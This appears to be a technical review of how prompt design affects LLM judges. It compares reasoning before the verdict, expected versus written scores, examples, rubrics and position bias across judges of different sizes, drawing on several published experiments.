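*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested instruction length on a task with little room for disagreement. Eleven language models marked short answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with a list of reference answers in the prompt. Human markers agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Two versions of the instructions, about 45 and 58 tokens long, only asked for a mark. Two longer versions, of 245 and 301 tokens, added rules, and the longest also gave examples of them (for instance, "December" is not enough if the answer is "December 20").

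The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, agreed slightly more with people when the instructions were longer, while the others agreed less. Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker judges can't follow many instructions at once, as the task-demand argument would predict.

But the longer prompts were also less clear. The 245-token version tells the judge to evaluate the answer as true or false, then to output only "correct" or "incorrect". It also tells the judge to reject any match that requires world knowledge, a rule the human markers did not have. The 301-token version requires one of two words but then offers "maybe correct" and "maybe incorrect" for hard cases. Strong judges may be better at working out what the developer wants from contradictory instructions. The test therefore shows that weaker judges did worse with these prompts, but not how much of the difference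 was due to length rather than unclear instructions.

Smaller judges had trouble with other parts of the prompt too. When Thakur and colleagues shuffled the reference answers, most small models changed their verdicts more often than large ones did. For example, Llama 2 7B's verdict on "Granite City", a nickname for Aberdeen, depended on where the matching reference appeared in the list. This task requires a judge to keep track of a list even if it knows nothing about Aberdeen.

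Longer prompts can also move the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares a base prompt with versions that add short or long in-context material, using judges that include GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Prompt | Accuracy, near-agreement items | Accuracy, ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.1% | 61.8% |
| Short added material | 97.7% | 65.0% |
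| Long added material | 93.6% | 66.3% |

The longest prompt was the best for ambiguous items and the worst for clearer ones, mainly because it made the judges stricter everywhere. This helped only where they had been too lenient. On ambiguous items, where the judges usually erred by being too lenient, the long prompt cut those errors from 297 to 229. On near-agreement items, it raised the number of overly strict verdicts from 14 to 139. A developer who tested the prompt only on ambiguous items would miss these added errors.

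### What an example can teach

A solved example can show a judge the form of the answer, the standard to apply, or how to do the task. Tests that only count correct verdicts don't distinguish between these effects.

The form of the answer is the easiest thing to teach with examples. Min and others (2022), cited in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), found that language models use examples as cues to the possible labels and the expected format. One or two examples should be enough for that. The results in *AltRA-Test* (2026) fit this pattern, although its statistic measures whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator, not how accurate the judge is. With up to 15 random examples on five datasets, the statistic mostly changed little after the first three to five, but two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples on one dataset. Shuffling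 the labels in the examples would be a more direct test. If accuracy stayed the same, the judge would be learning the form of the answer and not the reasons for it.

Developers can use examples to show a judge the standard people applied without having to describe it. Li and colleagues list several methods that put human assessments in the prompt. One of them, ALLURE, repeatedly adds cases the judge got badly wrong. But a judge may keep applying a standard it learned in training, despite the examples.

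Alloula and colleagues tested written definitions instead of solved examples. They had 13 models judge whether user requests were safe. Removing the definition of safety from the prompt changed accuracy by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then changed the definition, for instance so that any mention of sexual content was unsafe and any mention of self-harm was safe. On their multilingual dataset, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. When they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and kept the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges could therefore follow much of the new definition, but the familiar words led them to keep applying the old one. Solved examples might override that habit better than definitions do, but the habit would weaken their effect too.

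A judge is least likely to learn the task itself from three or eight examples. If it can't compare two summaries with a post, an example about a rent deposit can't teach it to notice that a summary leaves out vet bills. When a judge lacks a fact, information about the item works better than examples. Alloula and colleagues gave judges short explanations of recent slang and events, which raised the judges' F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 on average. With these explanations, Llama 70B and Command A came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 failed 14 of 20 grading tests on mathematics with the default prompt, but only 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written separately.

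A small judge could lack knowledge of the answer format, knowledge of the standard to apply, or the ability to compare two texts in detail. It is more likely than a large judge to answer in the wrong format, so a short example can help if the developer needs a written verdict. Reading the probabilities of "1" and "2" removes most of that problem without an example. The standard is probably a smaller obstacle on ordinary summaries, because training has already exposed the judge to common ideas of good writing, and a bigger one when the developer's rules are unusual. The ability to compare details is the hardest to supply, and each added example gives the judge more text to keep separate from the two it is comparing.

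However, if examples failed because PaLM 2 L already understood the task, as Lee and colleagues suggest, a weaker judge should have more to gain from them. Their table covers only the large model, so it can't settle this. The tests with smaller Qwen 3 judges are more relevant. Until a developer has tested both prompts on the judge they plan to use, starting with eight examples is riskier than starting with none.

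## An experiment that varies grading, scoring and reasoning together

Lee and colleagues varied the prompt for a single large judge that always compared two answers, so their results can't show whether reasoning has the same effect on a small judge or on a judge that sees one answer at a time. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both cases. They combined three grading formats with two ways of extracting the verdict, each with and without reasoning, and tried the resulting twelve formats on four judges.

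### Twelve formats and four judges

The judges were GPT-4o and three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B). In pointwise scoring, the judge rated one answer from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it was given two answers and scored each. In pairwise ranking, it was given two answers and chose the better one without scoring them. Wang, Zhang and Choi ran both pairwise formats with the answers presented in both orders.

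To elicit reasoning, the prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict, and the judge wrote the most likely token at each step. Wang, Zhang and Choi then recorded either the written verdict or the expected verdict, which is the average of the possible verdicts weighted by their probabilities. In pointwise scoring, the expected verdict is the expected score.

The experiment used two benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning, the last covering mathematics and code). Its overall score is the average of the four category scores, so one pair from the small chat category counts as much as four from the reasoning category. The second benchmark was the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A tie earned half a point.

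### What the expected verdict gains from ties

The expected verdict was more accurate than the written one in 92 of 120 cases, counting the RewardBench categories separately. In pointwise scoring, nearly all of the advantage comes from ties. Without reasoning, Llama gave both answers the same written score on 35% of RewardBench pairs. The right answer had the higher expected score on 69% of those pairs, while a tie counts as 50%. This difference accounts for about 6.7 points (0.35 × 19) of the 7.1-point gap between written and expected scores. GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs, and its expected scores were right on 72% of them. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

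A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties. With 99 possible scores instead of 9, Llama's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. Judges tend to use round numbers. When GPT-4o reasoned before scoring on MT-Bench, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each adjacent number 0.002.

Newer judges show the same pattern. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three recent models score 15,406 answers without reasoning and kept only the written verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 100, between 75% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five. Two random answers received the same score 10–14% of the time on that scale, compared with 24–30% on a five-point scale and 50–58% when the judge could only accept or reject. The scale affected the tie rate far more than the choice of judge did.

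In the pairwise formats, the advantage of the expected verdict depends on when the developer combines the results from the two response orders. Wang, Zhang and Choi chose a written verdict in each order and then combined the two, but for expected verdicts they averaged the probabilities first. They separated the effect of this timing from the effect of using expected verdicts in a version of pairwise ranking that allowed ties. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they picked the most likely verdict in each order before combining, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before picking. Expected verdicts gave 73.2%, whichever step came first. The developer therefore needs to keep the information in the probabilities until the two orders are combined, and how the final verdict is chosen after that hardly matters.

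Breaking ties lowers accuracy when the judge leans toward the wrong answer. When Mistral ranked hard chat pairs with reasoning, its written verdicts were 51.0% accurate and its expected verdicts were 39.3% accurate. Mistral often gave contradictory written verdicts in the two orders, and each contradiction earned half a point. Averaging the probabilities broke many of these ties in favor of the wrong answer, turning half points into errors. Thirteen of the cases in which the expected verdict did worse came from this category.

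### Scores that penalize doubt

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested rules that penalize an answer if the judge gives some probability to a low score. One takes the first percentile, the lowest score that the judge's probabilities do not almost rule out. Another subtracts a measure of downside risk from the expected score:

```
risk-adjusted score = m − √(average of (m − score)² over scores below m,
                            counting all other scores as 0)
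```

Here m is the expected score. Suppose a judge is certain that one summary deserves a 6, and gives another an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. The second has the higher expected score, 6.4. But subtracting its downside risk, √(0.4 × 2.4²) ≈ 1.5, leaves 4.9, so the first summary wins.

Without reasoning, this adjustment raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama and from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o, and it changed accuracy on MT-Bench by at most 0.2 points. The first percentile gave a larger gain over other whole-number scores. On MT-Bench, Llama reached 79.2% with the first percentile and 73.9% with the median, but the ordinary expected score was still more accurate, at 81.5%.

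### Opposite effects of reasoning

Removing the explanation had opposite effects on the small judges in pointwise scoring and pairwise ranking. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench with expected verdicts, first with reasoning and then without it:

| Judge | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% → 79.3% | 72.1% → 76.8% | 74.2% → 68.6% |
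| Mistral 7B | 63.8% → 72.1% | 68.1% → 71.0% | 63.9% → 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% → 75.2% | 70.5% → 70.8% | 69.7% → 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% → 88.0% | 87.1% → 87.6% | 88.6% → 90.5% |

Reasoning hurt small judges in pointwise scoring but helped them in pairwise ranking, so a developer who tested only one of these formats would reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for the other. Reasoning also changed which format worked best. Each of the three small judges did best in a pairwise format when it gave an explanation and in pointwise scoring when it didn't.

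The effect of reasoning also depends on how the developer extracts the verdict. Across the four judges, removing reasoning from pointwise scoring raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with expected scores but only 1.4 with written scores, so a test of written scores alone would have shown little harm from reasoning. GPT-4o's written scores became slightly less accurate without reasoning.

The results on MT-Bench are similar for the small judges, though less so for Llama:

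| Judge | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% → 81.5% | 82.3% → 81.2% | 80.0% → 76.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% → 74.0% | 80.0% → 80.4% | 73.5% → 65.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.1% → 81.6% | 78.3% → 80.9% | 75.4% → 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% → 83.2% | 86.3% → 86.8% | 87.3% → 85.9% |

GPT-4o's results are less consistent. Removing reasoning from pairwise ranking raised its score by 1.9 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 1.4 on MT-Bench. Lee and colleagues' large judge gained between 0 and 1.4 points from reasoning in a similar format. When large judges compare answers, prompting them to reason has a small effect that can be positive or negative.

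The type of question doesn't explain the reversal. These are Llama's results in each RewardBench category, again with expected verdicts:

| Category | Pairs | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 89.0% → 95.8% | 90.5% → 93.0% |
| Hard chat | 456 | 58.6% → 58.8% | 50.0% → 44.1% |
| Safety | 740 | 73.0% → 80.8% | 78.1% → 72.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 1,431 | 70.2% → 81.9% | 78.3% → 64.6% |

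An explanation should help most in mathematics and code, and in pairwise ranking it did. But when the same judge scored the same answers one at a time, it did 11.7 points worse if it explained itself. If every pair counted equally, removing reasoning would make Llama 8.4 points better at pointwise scoring and 8.5 points worse at pairwise ranking.

### Narrower verdict distributions

Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the harm in pointwise scoring to sharpening, the loss of uncertainty when a judge reasons first. They measured the standard deviation of the verdict distributions of GPT-4o and Llama, after rescaling every set of verdicts to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the RewardBench averages with and then without reasoning:

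| Format | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 0.039 → 0.103 | 0.060 → 0.101 |
| Pairwise scoring | 0.042 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.106 |
| Pairwise ranking | 0.002 → 0.065 | 0.215 → 0.318 |

On the nine-point scale, reasoning cut the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores from 0.8 points to 0.3, and Llama's from 0.8 to 0.5, so the expected score can add less. When Llama reasoned first, it gave tied scores to 27% of pairs instead of 35%, and its expected scores were right on 60% of the ties instead of 69%.

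Narrowing alone can't explain the results, though. It was greater for GPT-4o than for Llama, yet in pointwise scoring, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's performance by only 0.6 points and Llama's by 6.6. Narrowing also occurred in pairwise ranking, where reasoning helped Llama. A narrow distribution does little harm if the explanation leads to the right verdict, as the arithmetic of averaging over rationales would predict. Explaining the difference between the judges would require measuring how often their explanations were right, which the experiment did not do.

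Some of the lost spread may also be noise. If the spread reflected real doubt about an answer, it should be larger on pairs where people disagree, but the two were only weakly correlated. Reasoning did not consistently weaken this correlation. In pointwise scoring on MT-Bench, reasoning lowered it from 0.24 to 0.21 for GPT-4o but raised it from 0.14 to 0.21 for Llama.

Narrowing most clearly harms the judge's confidence. In pairwise ranking on MT-Bench, GPT-4o was more accurate with reasoning, but its probabilities were further from the average human label (a mean squared error of 0.136 with reasoning and 0.101 without). A developer who wants hard labels might accept that, but one who trains a reward model on soft labels has more reason to leave the reasoning out.

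Position bias changed in a similar way. Swapping the order of the answers moved GPT-4o's verdict on RewardBench by about 0.09 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with or without reasoning. The mean squared change, which gives large shifts more weight, was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. So with reasoning, most swaps changed almost nothing and a few reversed the verdict completely. Smaller shifts were more common without reasoning, and averaging the verdicts from both orders works better on those.

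### Two scores in one prompt

Wang, Zhang and Choi argue that a small judge doing pairwise ranking gains more from writing out its reasoning than it loses through sharpening, because comparison requires a stronger judge. They recommend pairwise ranking without reasoning for large judges and pointwise scoring without reasoning for small ones.

Pairwise scoring is a useful compromise, perhaps because writing the scores works as a short reasoning step. When the judges wrote no explanation, pairwise scoring on RewardBench was more accurate than ranking by 8.2 points for Llama, 11.9 for Mistral and 22.0 for Prometheus, but 1.1 to 4.4 points less accurate than pointwise scoring. On MT-Bench, it was within a point of pointwise scoring for Llama and Prometheus and 6.4 points better for Mistral, so the advice to score answers one at a time doesn't hold for every small judge.

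Small judges did fairly well in pairwise scoring, where they saw the same two texts as in pairwise ranking. This casts some doubt on the idea that they struggle mainly because they see two texts. The two formats differ in the verdict they require. In pairwise ranking, the judge had to answer ">" if the first answer was better and "<" if the second was. A judge can identify the better answer and still pick the wrong symbol, and an explanation lets it write "Assistant A is better" before translating that into a symbol.

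Prometheus's 33.4% on MT-Bench fits this explanation. A constant position bias cancels out across the two orders, so a score this far below chance means that the judge's verdicts contained information about which answer was better, but in reverse. Reversing every verdict would have given 66.6%. Prometheus may have confused the symbols, though it could also have actually favored worse answers. Replacing the symbols with "A" and "B" would help distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy recovered, the problem would be a task demand rather than an inability to compare answers.

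In a harder format, GPT-4o ranked six or seven answers at once. Its written rankings were 86.8% accurate on pairs from MT-Bench when it ranked the answers directly, and 83.7% accurate when it first took the intermediate step of writing a verdict for every pair. However, direct ranking had the most position bias.

### Unreadable verdicts and other weaknesses

The conditions with and without reasoning differed in more than whether the judge explained its verdict. Without reasoning, Wang, Zhang and Choi wrote the start of the small judges' reply, such as "Rating A:", and read the next token. With reasoning, the judge wrote freely and a program had to find the verdict in the text. If the program found none, the answer scored 1, or the pair counted as a tie in pairwise ranking.

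This could account for much of the harm in pointwise scoring. Suppose Llama's readable scores were just as accurate with reasoning as without, and a share f of its scores were unreadable, regardless of the answer's quality. An unreadable answer would nearly always lose, so pairs with one unreadable score would come out right about half the time. Overall accuracy would be

```
50% + (79.3% − 50%) × (1 − f)²
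```

With f = 12%, this gives 72.7%, which is Llama's accuracy with reasoning. To match the other two judges' accuracy with reasoning, f would have to be 21% for Mistral and 24% for Prometheus. Wang, Zhang and Choi do not report how often the program failed to find a score. It could also find the wrong number. In pointwise scoring, it used the last position where score tokens had most of the probability, so if a judge ended with "7 out of 9", the program would probably have read the score as 9.

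Failure rates this high are possible but not typical. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) asked four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a short justification and then a verdict. On two benchmarks, 92–100% of the verdicts were readable, but on LLMBar only 54% of Llama 3.1 8B's were, even after a second attempt with a revised prompt. In pairwise ranking, unreadable verdicts would make reasoning look less helpful, because good verdicts would turn into ties. They therefore can't explain why reasoning helped there, and the true benefit may be larger.

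The choice of judges also limits the result. The three small models are too close in size to show how the effect changes as models grow, and GPT-4o differs from them in much more than size. Prometheus is also a special case, because its developers trained it to write feedback before giving a verdict. Skipping the feedback departs from that training, which may explain why its pairwise ranking got so much worse. Yet the same change improved its pointwise scores by 10.6 points, so the departure from training can't fully explain the results. Llama and Mistral, which didn't have that training, show the same reversal.

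Chance is a smaller concern for the main result, because Llama's overall accuracy on RewardBench has a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points, far less than its changes of 6.6 and 5.6 points. GPT-4o's change of 0.6 points in pointwise scoring, however, could easily be noise. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried only one reasoning prompt for each format, and each explanation was short. Asking the judge to solve the problem first, or to check each answer against a list, might give a different result.

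### Later tests on newer judges

Later work mostly supports using the expected verdict, though not always. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that averaging sampled scores worked better than taking the single most likely score for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. It also found that reasoning added little once the prompt contained detailed criteria. *JudgeMoE*, by Liu and colleagues, found that averaging also has an advantage in newer small judges.

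Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that the method can also break down. They compared written ratings from 1 to 10, breaking ties at random, with expected scores from prompts that asked for the rating alone:

| Judge | Written rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 83% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 89% |
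| Selene 1 70B | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82% | 59% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 71% | 0% |

Prometheus had 0% accuracy on RewardBench because it did not follow the prompt, so the next token was not a rating. When Wang, Zhang and Choi started its reply for it, its accuracy was 75.2%. The 0% therefore reflects a failure to extract a rating rather than a failure of judgment.

Qwen3's result has a different cause. When Girrbach and colleagues asked whether the answer was good and read the probability of "yes", the model's accuracy was 87%, so it could tell good answers from bad. They attribute the result to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models split 10 into the tokens "1" and "0", so an answer that deserves a 10 could look like one that deserves a 1. A nine-point scale avoids this because every score is a single digit.

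The probabilities can also mislead after a judge has reasoned. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studied judges that check an answer step by step before giving a verdict. In structured output, the verdict token often had a probability above 0.999. With three Qwen 3.5 models, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, the probabilities tended to be higher when the verdict was wrong (AUROC 0.32–0.49). This is a more serious problem than narrowing, because when the two orders disagree, averaging favors the more confident verdict, which for such a judge would more often be wrong.

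There is less new evidence on whether small judges need reasoning to compare answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation from judges' prompts and measured how consistent their verdicts were. On hard items, Qwen3 30B became much less consistent, while some of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. This fits the pairwise-ranking results, though it concerns consistency rather than accuracy.

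Gondara and colleagues had judges compare answers without reasoning, and a judge's size did not reliably predict how well it did. When the two answers were identical, Qwen 3.5 9B correctly called a tie 99.6% of the time. Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, did so 42.3% of the time and otherwise mostly chose the first answer. A recent small judge may therefore be able to make comparisons that small judges in 2024 could not.

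Wang, Zhang and Choi got all their explanations by prompting models to reason. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that models trained to reason were more accurate judges than models without that training, even when the latter were given better prompts. For models trained to reason, longer reasoning may matter less on easy tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, lowering the reasoning effort only reduced accuracy from 96.5% to 96.4% on a task where most items were clear.

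## Tests across model sizes: where reasoning before the verdict helps and where it hurts

To find out whether reasoning helps large judges and hurts small ones, researchers need to test at least one small judge and one large one on the same items, each with and without reasoning. If every judge reasons first, a test can show that small judges are less accurate, but not that reasoning made them so. Several tests across model sizes include only some of these conditions. They also differ in whether the judge is prompted to reason or trained to.

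### The 2022 result behind the claim

The idea that reasoning helps large judges goes back at least to Bai and colleagues, who tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on 438 pairs of replies. About half the pairs came from an older set that had become too easy, with models choosing the better reply well over 90% of the time. Bai and colleagues wrote the other 217, which were harder and mostly about subtle kinds of harm. In some, the better reply is harmless and helpful, while the worse one is evasive.

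Reasoning before the verdict made the larger models significantly more accurate, and averaging the probabilities from five sampled rationales improved accuracy a little further. The paper's text doesn't give accuracies for the smaller models or claim that reasoning hurt them.

Part of the gain may come from the judges' training rather than from reasoning. The graph's caption describes the judges as pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, but according to the body of the paper, some had already been through RLHF for helpfulness. When Bai and colleagues later produced training labels, they used a pretrained model for direct verdicts and an RLHF model for reasoning, because the RLHF model usually wrote better rationales. If they did the same on the 438 pairs, the judges that reasoned also had different training from those that gave direct verdicts.

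Another experiment in the same paper tested written reasoning when models revised answers rather than judged them. A model replied to a harmful request, then either revised its reply directly or wrote a critique first. A 52-billion-parameter reward model scored the revisions for harmlessness. Small models' revisions generally scored higher with a critique, while large models' revisions scored about the same either way. Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

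A flawed critique probably does less damage when a model is revising a reply than when it is comparing two. Revision always aims to make the reply less harmful, and an exaggerated complaint still pushes it that way. In a comparison, an exaggerated complaint about the better reply leads to the wrong verdict. A small model's reasoning could therefore be good enough for revising replies but too poor for judging them.

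### Three sizes with one prompt

In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM 2 on the summary pairs. They also measured how often each judge chose the same position after they swapped the summaries:

| Judge | Accuracy | Same position in both orders | Usual position in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

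Larger judges were clearly more accurate and less biased by position, but all three apparently reasoned before giving a verdict. The position test used the prompt that gave detailed instructions and asked for reasoning, and the large model's 78.0% is its accuracy with that prompt. Lee and colleagues report no accuracy for the two smaller models with any other prompt. The smallest might have done better or worse without reasoning, so these results can't support either half of the claim.

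Chance differences between the two rationales are unlikely to be the main cause of these contradictory verdicts. If they were, the smallest judge would have chosen the first position both times about as often as it chose the second both times. It chose the second 99% of the time, so it had a strong, systematic bias.

The effect of this bias on accuracy depends on how often the probabilities, averaged over both orders, gave the right verdict when a judge chose the same position twice. If they did so half the time, the large, small and extra-small models must have been right on 84%, 80% and 79% of the remaining pairs to reach their overall accuracies, and position bias would account for most of the extra-small model's shortfall. If they did so 60% of the time, the figures for the large and extra-small models become 82% and 66%, and position bias would explain very little of the shortfall. The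 remaining pairs also differ between judges. A strongly biased judge gives consistent verdicts mainly when one summary is obviously better, which raises its accuracy on those pairs.

### Fifteen methods and 25 models

In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test with 25 open models and 15 ways of asking for a pairwise verdict. They used four datasets with human labels and averaged accuracy over both orders of the two answers. Some methods ask for the verdict directly, while others have the judge analyze the answers first.

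The direct verdicts already show that accuracy doesn't always rise with size. LLMBar-Natural has 100 ordinary pairs, to set beside the 319 misleading ones in LLMBar-Adversarial:

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.0% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.5% | 79.3% |
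| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0% | 83.1% |

Larger Llama 2 models were much better on ordinary pairs but worse on adversarial ones. The 7-billion-parameter version was near chance on both. The 70-billion version could recognize many signs of a good answer, but the misleading answers in adversarial pairs also have those signs. Only the stronger Llama 3.1 models usually picked the better answer in these pairs. A judge that scores near 50% on adversarial pairs can therefore be weaker than one that scores 32%. The model's generation matters as well as its size, since Llama 3.1 8B matched or beat Llama 2 70B on adversarial pairs and was only slightly behind on ordinary ones.

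Among the 15 methods, the improved ones tended to help less capable models more. This is partly expected, because a judge at 55% has more room to improve than one at 85%. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that only strong judges benefit from more elaborate methods.

PrePair, in which the judge analyzes each answer separately before comparing them, was the best method on average. But when Liu and colleagues ranked the methods by the highest accuracy each reached with its most suitable model, PrePair came seventh. Its high average probably comes largely from gains with weaker judges, as in Jeong and colleagues' earlier test, where it helped GPT-3.5 greatly and GPT-4o not at all. PrePair is a form of prompted reasoning, so this pattern is the opposite of the usual claim. The benefit may come from analyzing the answers separately rather than from the reasoning itself.

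Other elaborate prompts lowered accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested the prompts from three popular benchmarks, which often contain detailed instructions about how to evaluate and what to output:

| Prompt | 25 models, all data | GPT-4o, all data | 25 models, MT-Bench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 66.2% | 85.7% | 70.7% | 79.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 64.8% | 83.0% | 72.1% | 83.2% |
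| WildBench | 64.0% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 59.4% | 81.1% | 63.1% | 83.7% |

On all the data together, GPT-4o lost accuracy with all three benchmark prompts, as the open models did, and with two of them it lost more than the open models. On MT-Bench alone, the AlpacaEval prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.9 points and lowered the open models' average by 7.6. People expect this pattern from reasoning, but GPT-4o's gain is only about 8 of 200 pairs.

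The models ranked in largely the same order across methods. A better method could raise a weak judge's accuracy considerably, but seldom above that of a much stronger judge.

### Qwen 3 with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* has the full design, with three small models that a developer can run with or without a thinking mode. The Qwen 3 judges had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and compared every pair in RewardBench in both orders. The prompts were the same in both modes, and the judges wrote their verdicts. Each cell gives accuracy without and then with thinking:

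| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |
| Average | 51.9% → 62.0% | 67.6% → 77.9% | 79.1% → 89.7% |

Thinking didn't lower the accuracy of any model in any category. The average gain was nearly the same at each size (10.1, 10.3 and 10.6 points), but the way the gain changed with size differed by category.

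On ordinary chat, reasoning improved the smallest model's score by 19 points and the largest model's by 1, because the largest already made almost no errors without it. On hard chat the pattern reversed, with gains of 2, 14 and 19 points from the smallest model to the largest. Most of the hard chat pairs come from LLMBar-Adversarial, so a judge needs to notice when an attractive answer doesn't do what the instruction asked. The smallest model seldom noticed this however long it reasoned, and its 2-point gain could be chance.

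On mathematics and code, thinking raised accuracy by 19 points for the smallest model, 21 for the middle one and 19 for the largest. Because the larger models made fewer errors to begin with, the share of errors removed grew with size, from 39% to 62% to 83%. The benefit was still large for the smallest model, which went from guessing to judging 70% of pairs correctly.

Thinking had almost no effect on safety judgments for the two smaller models. The way models are trained to reason may explain this, though the researchers didn't test that directly. Developers usually train reasoning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which helps a judge work out which of two solutions is right. Judging safety requires applying a policy about what to refuse, and such training gives a model little practice at that.

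Thinking also reduced position bias in the 4-billion-parameter model, the only size tested for it. On a sample of 1,000 items, the model gave the same verdict in both answer orders 83.4% of the time without thinking and 91.3% with it. The biggest improvement was again on mathematics and code, from 76.4% to 96.4%. A judge that has found an error in one solution can base its verdict on that error rather than on the order of the solutions.

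### Examples, rubrics and reference answers at three sizes

The same researchers tried other ways to help the judges without thinking. They put three, five or seven solved examples in the prompt, added a rubric for each part of the benchmark, supplied a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or combined repeated verdicts. The table gives the average accuracy over the four categories, and the computation relative to the plain prompt:

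| Addition to the plain prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% | 1× |
| Seven examples | 56.4% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 7–10× |
| Rubric | 52.9% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 1.2–1.4× |
| Reference answer | 50.7% | 70.9% | 85.3% | 1.2–1.6× |
| Repeated verdicts | 53.8% | 68.1% | 80.0% | 3× |
| Thinking | 62.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 1.3–4.3× |

Adding a reference answer comes closest to the pattern of helping large judges and hurting small ones. It raised the largest model's score by 6 points and the middle one's by 3, but lowered the smallest one's by about 1. A reference helps only if the judge can compare it with both answers, and for a very weak judge it is mostly more text to keep track of.

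Seven examples improved each model's score by 4 to 5 points, whereas in Lee and colleagues' tests examples were mostly useless or harmful to a much larger judge. Lee and colleagues saw a benefit only for harmlessness, and here too the two smaller models gained most on safety (10 and 8 points). On mathematics and code, three, five or seven examples gave the two smaller models no real gain and the largest model 2 to 4 points. The smaller models' results fit the idea that an example can teach a judge which standard to apply but not how to find a mistake in a proof.

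On safety, the rubric worked very differently at different sizes:

| Prompt, safety pairs | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Seven examples | 58.0% | 79.8% | 91.7% |
| Rubric | 44.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% |
| Thinking | 48.1% | 71.7% | 87.7% |

Rubrics improved safety accuracy only for the two larger models, although the paper says they did so consistently across model sizes. The smallest model scored 3.8 points lower with the rubric than without it. It did best with examples, at 58.0%, so it could learn something about the safety standard from solved cases that it couldn't get from written rules. That score also complicates the paper's conclusion that this model is too small to judge safety, which rests on its scores below 50% with the plain prompt and with thinking.

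Thinking was the best addition on average at all three sizes, but it required extra computation. The paper puts this at 1.3 to 2.9 times, although its table lists 4.28 times for the smallest model on mathematics and code. These figures count operations, not time. A model reads the tokens of a prompt in parallel but writes its reasoning one token at a time, and a developer can process the same seven examples once and reuse the result for every pair. So in practice, examples add less time and computation relative to thinking than the table suggests.

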